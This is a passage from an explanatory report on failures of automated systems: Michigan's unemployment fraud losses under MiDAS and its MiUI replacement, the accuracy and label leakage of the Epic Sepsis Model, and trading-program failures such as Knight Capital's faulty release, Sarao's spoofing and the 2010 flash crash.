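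Federal law created much of the exposure to fraud. Congress set up Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for freelancers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. States had to let applicants certify their own eligibility and backdate their claims, and for about four months Congress added $600 a week to every benefit. The largest first payment a new claimant could receive rose from $1,448 before the pandemic to more than $19,000 by late July.

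Managers also made fraud easier. They dropped a ten-day hold that gave employers time to dispute a claim. They let people backdate ordinary state claims too, which federal law did not require. At the end of March they broke up the 76-person investigations unit and sent many of its staff to answer telephones. In April they removed all but one of the filters in Fraud Manager, the program that screened claims for signs of fraud, because they thought some filters were stopping too many honest people. They also let applicants prove their identity over the phone by answering questions about details like their address and date of birth, which a thief could have answered using purchased personal data.

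The software also had faults. Fraud Manager ran in the evening, which did no harm while the ten-day hold existed. Once the hold was gone, someone could file a claim, certify it and receive money before that night's screening. Nobody at the agency seems to have realised this until mid-May, when staff noticed, among other things, six claims that paid into the same bank account. On 19 May the agency stopped all payments and fixed the order of the steps. It later estimated that it might have paid $1.5 billion on higher-risk claims before screening them. In April the agency had also set the system to release claims held over driving-licence mismatches, but a coding error made it release claims held for other reasons too, such as a mismatch with Social Security records.

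The agency blamed the sequencing fault on a developer, while Deloitte called it an unintended result of the changes managers had ordered. Both accounts could be right. The hold was there for employers, but it also gave the screening time to work, and apparently nobody asked what else depended on the hold before removing it. On 6 April the state's technology department had drawn up a document saying the changes needed more development and testing, but the agency's leaders never signed it. Deloitte examined 18 system changes and, for half of them, could not find the approval form that the agency's own policy required.

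People who were supposed to check claims helped with some of the theft. Federal prosecutors charged a contractor with releasing payments on hundreds of fraudulent claims, worth more than $2 million. The agency dismissed her on 17 June but discovered on 30 June that she was still using the system.

### How much the state lost

In December 2021 Deloitte estimated that Michigan's unemployment agency had paid between $8.4 billion and $8.51 billion on likely fraudulent claims from March 2020 to September 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent jobless claims*. That is more than a fifth of the roughly $39 billion the agency paid out. Deloitte attributed $2.7–2.8 billion to impostors and $5.6–5.7 billion to real claimants who appeared to have misrepresented their eligibility. It also estimated that the agency had blocked another $43.7 billion.

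The misrepresentation figure is harder to interpret than the impostor figure, because identity theft is always deliberate. Earlier that December, the state's auditor found that the agency had paid $3.9 billion to 347,437 people who were ineligible only because the state had used the wrong eligibility criteria. The agency believed that some of this money was also in Deloitte's misrepresentation total, but the Michigan Chamber, a business group, noted that the size of the overlap was unclear. Some of the people in Deloitte's total may therefore have answered the state's questions truthfully. Michigan had already mistaken confusion for fraud once, so it had good reason to check this before calling the whole sum fraud.

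The $43.7 billion figure is even less certain. It is an estimate of payments that were never made, so it must rest on assumptions about how long the false claims would have kept drawing benefits. It also depends on the blocked claims being fraudulent, but the agency's screening had stopped many honest people.

MiDAS was not the only cause of these losses. Over 97% of the money was federal, paid under emergency rules that applied nationwide, and California, which used a different system, confirmed at least $20 billion in fraudulent payments. But MiDAS also made the losses harder to deal with afterwards. In its *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency admitted that the system could not issue fraud findings specific to the emergency programmes, such as those involving false documents about eligibility for pandemic assistance, so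 the agency could not impose the penalties that federal rules required. By then the agency had recovered $90.6 million, about 1% of Deloitte's estimate. It was also reprogramming MiDAS to comply with a court order that halted collection from more than 1.8 million claimants.

### Wrongly accusing and wrongly paying

Any fraud filter will pay some thieves and block some honest claimants. Making it stricter reduces the first mistake but increases the second, so choosing a sensible setting requires deciding how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

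The agency faced this choice openly in May 2020, when it restored some checks and then stopped payment on 640,000 claims because it could not verify who had filed them. Of those claimants, 340,000 had already been receiving money. Resolving the cases by hand would have taken at least a year. In June the agency began clearing some of them automatically after claimants uploaded documents. It then released in bulk the types of cases that it estimated had a fraud rate of 7–8%.

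At a fraud rate of 7.5%, the agency was holding back about 12 honest people for every thief, so releasing the claims was less reckless than it sounds, although some did turn out to be fraudulent. Keeping them on hold would have been justified only if paying one thief was worse than leaving 12 people without income for months in a pandemic. Reasonable people could disagree about that, partly because a first payment of $19,000 is a large sum to give a criminal.

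The accusations of 2013–2015 are much harder to defend. The computer alone produced between five and six wrong fraud findings for every correct one, and each wrong finding could cost an innocent person five times the benefit received. No plausible weighing of false accusations against missed fraud would justify that. The agency does not seem to have weighed them at all, because it did not know its error rate.

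A shortage of investigators helps explain how one agency could do so badly in both directions, which the trade-off alone does not. A filter only picks out claims that look suspicious. Investigators then have to find out which ones are fraudulent, and good investigators reduce both kinds of mistake. Both times, the agency had taken its investigators off this work, first to save money and later to answer the phones, and relied on shortcuts instead. Under the early MiDAS, it could treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud, and in June 2020 it cleared some claims on the basis of an uploaded document alone.

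The 2013 rules were also aimed at the wrong people to prevent the later fraud. A 400% penalty deters real claimants, because the state can find them and seize their wages and tax refunds, but it doesn't deter someone using a stranger's name. Pursuing mismatched records more aggressively would not have stopped that person either.

In both periods, outside pressure pushed the agency toward the mistakes it was making. In the first, each false fraud finding could bring in penalty income, while claimants bore the harm. In the second, legislators were demanding faster payments, and nearly all of the money at risk was federal. On 4 June 2020, two weeks after the agency had found claims getting past its screening, 20 state representatives asked the governor to replace its leaders because it was paying people too slowly. The director, Steve Gray, had earlier campaigned to undo the harm from MiDAS's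 fraud findings. In April, several of his administrators had worried that he did not see fraud prevention as a high priority, although he denied having said so. They decided not to take their concerns to the department that oversaw the agency.

The agency did improve. By the state's account, fraud fell to 0.57% of cases between October 2020 and September 2021, and the governor ordered the agency not to suspend its fraud screening without the approval of the department's director. In April 2021 the agency held about 100,000 suspicious new claims before paying anything on them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA Stops New Wave of Imposter Claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2021). The low fraud rate does not show how many honest people the same checks turned away or delayed.

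### MiUI, the replacement

Michigan has now replaced MiDAS with a new system, MiUI. It was due to open to employers in December 2025, but technical problems delayed it, according to NFIB's *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026). Employers began using its tax functions on 23 February 2026. The benefits side was planned for the summer but opened on 9 November, after a week-long shutdown in which staff transferred claimants' records. The aim is to automate routine cases so that staff can spend more time on complicated ones, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026). People can no longer file a new claim by phone.

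Since the changeover to MiUI, claimants must certify that they are still eligible every week instead of every two weeks. The new schedule or the shutdown may cause some to receive notices that they are late. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency will review each case individually and expects to excuse most of them. The agency has also urged claimants to answer any questionnaire promptly. Under MiDAS, an unanswered questionnaire could lead to a fraud finding, so claimants would benefit from a public statement of how MiUI handles them.

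The agency does not appear to have published any test of how accurately MiUI decides claims or flags fraud. *MiUI Overview* (2026), from the state's accountants' association, MICPA, mentions a testing tool, but the tool is for helping employers prepare wage reports. The agency advertises "robust anti-fraud protections", but outsiders cannot judge them without error rates for both honest and fraudulent claims.

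Deloitte supplies the new system under a ten-year contract worth more than $78 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022). The agency chose Deloitte less than a year after the company published its estimate of the fraud. There is no evidence that Deloitte skewed the figures, but a large loss strengthened the case for buying a replacement. Deloitte staff had also worked alongside the agency's investigators since July 2020, so when Deloitte calculated how much fraud the agency had blocked, it was partly evaluating its own work.

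## A hospital sepsis alert in wide use before independent testing

Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules that people had written, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model learned its rule from the records of past patients. It alerts doctors and nurses to patients who may be developing sepsis, and the staff decide how to respond. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent test. The model did much worse in that test than its developer had reported.

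Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, report more than 1.7 million US cases a year, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or leaving for hospice care. Antibiotics and fluids help most when given early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many less dangerous illnesses, so an alert would be valuable if it came a few hours before doctors recognized the sepsis themselves.

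### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems sells the software in which many hospitals keep their patient records. It built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, using a method called penalised logistic regression:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is an item in the record, such as age, temperature, a laboratory result or a drug the patient has received. Each b is a weight the software learned from past cases. "Penalised" means training keeps the weights smaller, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns.

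The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and an alert goes out when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

### How it reached hundreds of hospitals

The model came as part of a record system that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals also had reason to want it because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Epic had 170 customers using the model by 2021.

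Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the model's full formula and accuracy figures (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). But outside researchers could not check those figures, and few hospitals seem to have done so. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

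Medical-device law left a gap here. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose disease, but a 2016 law exempts some of it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals.
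- It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A company that believes its product meets all four criteria can sell it without asking the FDA first. Epic's model appears to have come into wide use without FDA review.

The current guidance is less favourable to sepsis alerts. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, the FDA takes the view that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task" fails the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* explains that the FDA dropped time-critical use as a reason for failing the third condition that same month, but software that fails any one condition still counts as a device. The training provider CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of regulated devices. The guidance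 is not binding, though, and the FDA does not seem to have said publicly how it classifies Epic's model. It has authorised at least one other sepsis prediction tool.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh and his colleagues examined 38,455 admissions to Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria or contained a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Of the admissions, 2,552 (7%) met this definition.

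Singh's team judged the model mainly by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Singh's team found 0.63.

An AUC doesn't tell a hospital how many alarms its staff will have to answer. At the threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Per 1,000 admissions, with rounding, that comes to:

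| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| All admissions | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

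Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more septic patients than the 44 missed in the table, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. The hospital itself used the low threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range.

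The company made a better argument in its statement to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". These patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have mattered a great deal. Of the 1,709 septic patients who triggered no alert, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore found 183 of the roughly 870 septic patients who were not treated in time, or about one in five, and it raised 38 alerts for each one it found.

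Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, although billing practices vary between hospitals, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" by its own definition. But a model trained on that definition learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

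### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and often antibiotics. Those orders go into the record, and antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so ordering them could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this leakage because the data used to predict the answer already contains information about it. AI as Normal Technology notes that Epic's own evaluation counted such cases as successes.

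Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by evaluating the same model three times on 77,582 admissions to Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Each successive evaluation excluded more of the model's later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
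|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that a clinician suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as picking patients at random would have been. This row matters so much because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition, so even a prediction made before "onset" often came after someone had noticed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this as a mismatch between when information reaches the model and when clinicians need the prediction.

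Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains fewer test results. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that left out doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and nurses' assessments. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model had fallen by the same amount, it would have dropped to about 0.53, so the earlier timing may explain more of the decline than leakage does. Either way, the model gave clinicians at this hospital almost no help before they had begun to act.

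Epic responded that other hospitals had used the model with different procedures and published good results for patients, according to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One before-and-after study, which Dutta and colleagues describe, gives this some support. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once the alert was in place. But the study identified septic patients by their billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Another group, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

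Accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. Some of that range comes from how researchers measured accuracy, since Kamran and colleagues got both 0.47 and 0.87 from the same hospital by counting different predictions. Some also comes from differences between patients. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

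### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. More importantly, Epic now has each health system train the model on data from its own past patients. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

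The first large outside test appeared in February 2026. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

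False alarms remain a problem. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed for that ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at the Georgia hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% sensitivity is also favorable to the alert because it leaves out some septic patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that window. In Michigan, these were 30% of all septic patients. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there drops to about 42%.

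Another difficulty is that the new model learned a definition called Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as septic only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis is never treated counts as healthy, and an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. The official onset may also come too late to be a useful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians on when they would have treated eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicts that onset three hours ahead could still alert clinicians four hours after they would have started treatment.

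### Testing and adapting a tool on site

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in and around Boston, tested the new version before using it in patient care. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024 with its scores hidden from clinicians. When staff can see alerts, an alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic, which makes the alert appear correct. This form of shadow testing avoids that problem, which Wong and colleagues could not.

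Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the model would have flagged 212 of every 1,000 patients, including about 24 with sepsis, and missed another five with sepsis. These results are not fairly comparable with the much worse ones in the 2021 study (22 caught and 44 missed), because two-thirds of the Boston patients went home from the emergency department and most of them were easy to rule out. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

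The test for leakage gave mixed results. Discarding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics left the Sepsis-3 result unchanged, but discarding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. The model may still depend somewhat on clinicians' suspicions, or the remaining patients may be harder to tell apart.

Duke University built its own tool, Sepsis Watch, from its patients' records. It trained the model on admissions from 2014 and 2015 and tested it on patients from 2018, which shows whether a model still works after a few years of changing practice. AI as Normal Technology cites a study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins of the painstaking work clinicians then did to fit the tool into the hospital's routines. Wong and colleagues say that Sepsis Watch's reported accuracy is generally higher than that of Epic's second version. But Duke's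 definition of sepsis required an order for a blood culture, so even this in-house tool depended on doctors' judgement.

Good accuracy does not guarantee fewer deaths, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether the new version helps patients survive.

### Reasons to alter medical records

The researchers who ran these tests all assumed the records were honest. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued that people in medicine have unusually strong reasons to change a model's input. American doctors and hospitals are paid according to what they record, and some already exaggerate diagnoses to earn more. When insurers use software to approve claims, a provider can gain by finding the wording, codes or image that gets a claim approved. The change may be small, and each statement in the record may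 be defensible on its own.

Whether such a provider is an insider depends on whose system it is. A hospital is an outsider to the insurer's claims software but an insider to the sepsis alert it runs. Both systems may use the same record, so an entry written to satisfy an insurer can also distort a clinical prediction. A hospital has less incentive to trigger a bedside alert falsely, since an alert alone brings in no money, but it might still use one to support a more expensive diagnosis.

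There is still little public evidence that anyone has deceived a medical model in this way. The sepsis research offers stronger evidence of a milder problem, in which billing practices and extra vigilance change the records without any dishonesty. This problem weakened both Epic's original training data and the study that found fewer deaths.

There is firmer evidence that outsiders have interfered with the design of medical alerts. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, another seller of patient-record software, had admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for alerts intended to increase prescriptions of its drugs. The opioid maker had paid to influence the rule behind the alerts, so nobody had to falsify a patient's record.

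## Automated trading: Knight Capital's faulty release and spoofed orders

A nurse can ignore a bad sepsis alert, but a trading program usually acts before anyone has seen its decision. Each order that finds a match becomes a binding trade, and a program can make thousands of trades in a few seconds. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on such trades because of its own mistake. Outsiders can also exploit trading programs. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, made money for years by spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel.

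### The server Knight missed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to open on 1 August. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, later pieced together what went wrong. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives this sequence:

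1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, which had told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012 Knight's new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
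4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had traded and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

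Other traders could not tell Knight's mistaken orders from real supply and demand. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### What could have stopped it

Knight did not require a second technician to check new installations on SMARS. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme had not opened yet, so Knight could not see how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

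Knight also had a warning. At about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began emailing a group of employees. The 97 emails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

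A more basic control would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now switched it on there too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response when software fails, but it is safe only if the older version still works. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer, and the SEC said staff needed clear guidance on when to do that.

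### How a spoofed order misleads other programs

Knight's orders were accidental, but a spoofer can move prices deliberately and with far fewer trades, because other traders also react to the offers in an exchange's order book, which nobody has accepted yet. In the example below, a trader adds an offer to sell 600 contracts at 100.50.

| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts on offer before | Contracts on offer after |
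|---|---|---|---|
| 100.50 | | 120 | 720 |
| 100.25 | | 100 | 100 |
| 100.00 | | 80 | 80 |
| 99.75 | 80 | | |
| 99.50 | 100 | | |
| 99.25 | 120 | | |
| **Total** | **300** | **300** | **900** |

No trade takes place, because buyers would take the cheaper offers first, and the best prices on each side stay the same. But sellers are now offering three contracts for every one that buyers want. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's case against Sarao, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), many traders and their programs treat such an imbalance as a sign that the price will fall. Some of them sell, and others lower the price they are willing to pay. If the cheapest offer drops to 99.75, the trader can buy for 0.25 less than before and cancel his offer of 600.

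The programs err by treating the large order as evidence that the trader wants to sell. They cannot ignore large orders, because many are genuine and do push prices down. Cancelling an order does not prove bad faith, since honest traders often change their minds.

Spoofing is older than electronic trading. According to *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015), when traders shouted prices on an exchange floor, anyone who failed to honour a price soon found that nobody would deal with him. An electronic order book adds together all the orders at each price and hides who placed them, so other traders can no longer punish a bluffer.

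### The case against Sarao

Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. In 2009 he asked for changes to a commercial trading program so that it could keep several large sell orders near the market price and move them whenever they might be filled. The CFTC compared these orders with everyone else's on 12 days between 2010 and 2014.

| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
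|---|---|---|
| Average order | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Changes per order | 161 | fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without a trade | over 99% | under 49%, for orders of similar size |

When British regulators questioned him in 2014, Sarao said he rarely placed such orders, though he had placed nearly 20,000. He also told them he had complained to the exchange about manipulation by high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

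Police arrested him in April 2015, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. The profit of about $40 million that the CFTC had alleged came from all his E-mini trading over several years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) put his gain from four spoofing methods at at least $12.9 million. The court ordered him to give up that sum and pay a $25.7 million civil penalty, and permanently banned him from trading, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

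In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors had asked the judge not to give him more prison time because he had helped them identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

### Did he cause the crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes, with no news to explain it. E-mini S&P 500 futures lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 within four minutes.

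Later that year, staff at the SEC and the CFTC attributed the crash to an already unsettled market and one very large sale. The fund manager Waddell & Reed used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4 billion, starting at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders started passing the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. This required no deception, because the program's rule was poorly suited to a market with few buyers.

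Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues also point to a large automated sale. They examined records of individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell.

In 2015 the US authorities named Sarao as another cause of the crash. His program ran from 12:17 to 2:40 on the afternoon of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders. By 2:40 they almost equalled all the buy orders in the book. The E-mini fell 3.6% over that period, and the CFTC said his orders contributed to the imbalance behind the fall. It argued that this imbalance helped drain the market of buyers, which contributed to the crash. Lofchie, in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, notes that the agency supported its case with a report by Berkeley professor Terrence Hendershott. Sarao admitted to the CFTC's allegations, but neither he in his criminal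 plea nor the CFTC in its account said that he alone caused the crash.

The timing complicates the government's case because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steep fall began. He kept placing and cancelling other large orders by hand until 2:45. But if his influence came mainly from the program, the program must have weakened the market before the fall.

In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested whether order-book imbalances like Sarao's move prices. Using order-book data from 34 days, they estimated how much the price changed in the five seconds after an imbalance appeared. Adding 2,400 sell contracts at the price levels he typically used lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%), while the fall on 6 May was about 500 basis points, or 5%. Even if that effect had repeated every five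 seconds while his program ran that afternoon, and grown in proportion to his larger orders, it would have added up to only about 0.3%. They also found similarly lopsided order books on several days in late April and early May that did not end in a crash.

Peterson reached a similar conclusion from Sarao's profits, which were about $12.50 per contract or less on most of the days he examined. The E-mini's smallest price movement is worth $12.50 per contract, and the price fell by more than 200 times that amount in the crash.

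Both calculations mostly describe ordinary days, and a market short of buyers could react more strongly. Aldrich and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, because outsiders do not know how the programs trading that day worked. Some programs may have treated distant sell orders as a reason to stop buying. Even then, the researchers argue, Sarao could not have foreseen the result. But BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that the judge who sentenced him insisted on some punishment for endangering the global economy.

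Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer another explanation for why prices fell so far. Traders normally keep prices in line across markets by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. When they stopped, at about 2:44, a large seller in one market could no longer reach buyers in the others. The E-mini was already falling fast by then, so their withdrawal probably deepened the crash rather than starting it.

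On this evidence, Sarao repeatedly distorted prices by small amounts and may have slightly weakened an already weak market. The large sale better explains the crash, and there is little evidence that the crash would not have happened without him.

### A false report from a trusted account

Outsiders can also mislead trading programs without placing an order. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, removing some $136 billion from the value of the S&P 500. The indices recovered within minutes, once the Associated Press and the White House had denied the report.

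INSEAD Knowledge lists this crash among the flash crashes of electronic markets. Some firms had programs that traded on words in news reports, but people read the tweet too, and it is unclear how much of the selling was done by programs and how much by people. Checking that the message came from the agency's real account would not have stopped a program from trading on it, because the message did come from that account. Waiting for a second news source would have helped, but firms that wait lose money to faster ones whenever the news is true.

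### Limits, halts and surveillance

The main American safeguard against a failure like Knight's already existed in 2012. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the broker's controls comply.

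Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule after mostly listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight desk lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data in live trading, and the firm fixed little beyond that fault. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first case under the rule. Knight's trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, so the risk of a similar loss gave brokers a stronger reason than the fine to install limits that worked.

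A trading halt, or circuit breaker, can pause a whole market or a single stock. On 6 May 2010 the exchange's software paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price began to rise almost immediately afterwards. The pause may have given buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that it caused the recovery, because prices in the futures and share markets stayed out of line with each other for several more minutes. They also found that the public feed of share trades had been running late. The recovery began just after the feed started marking those trades as delayed, so traders may have returned because they could trust the data again.

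Restricting trading in a stock on one exchange can also send sellers to venues where they get worse prices. According to CME Group, which runs the market for E-minis, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders moved to venues with fewer buyers, and less than two minutes later someone sold Accenture shares for a cent each. The venues later cancelled such trades. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on rules to pause trading when a stock's price moved too far, and US exchanges now apply the same price limits to each stock at the same time.

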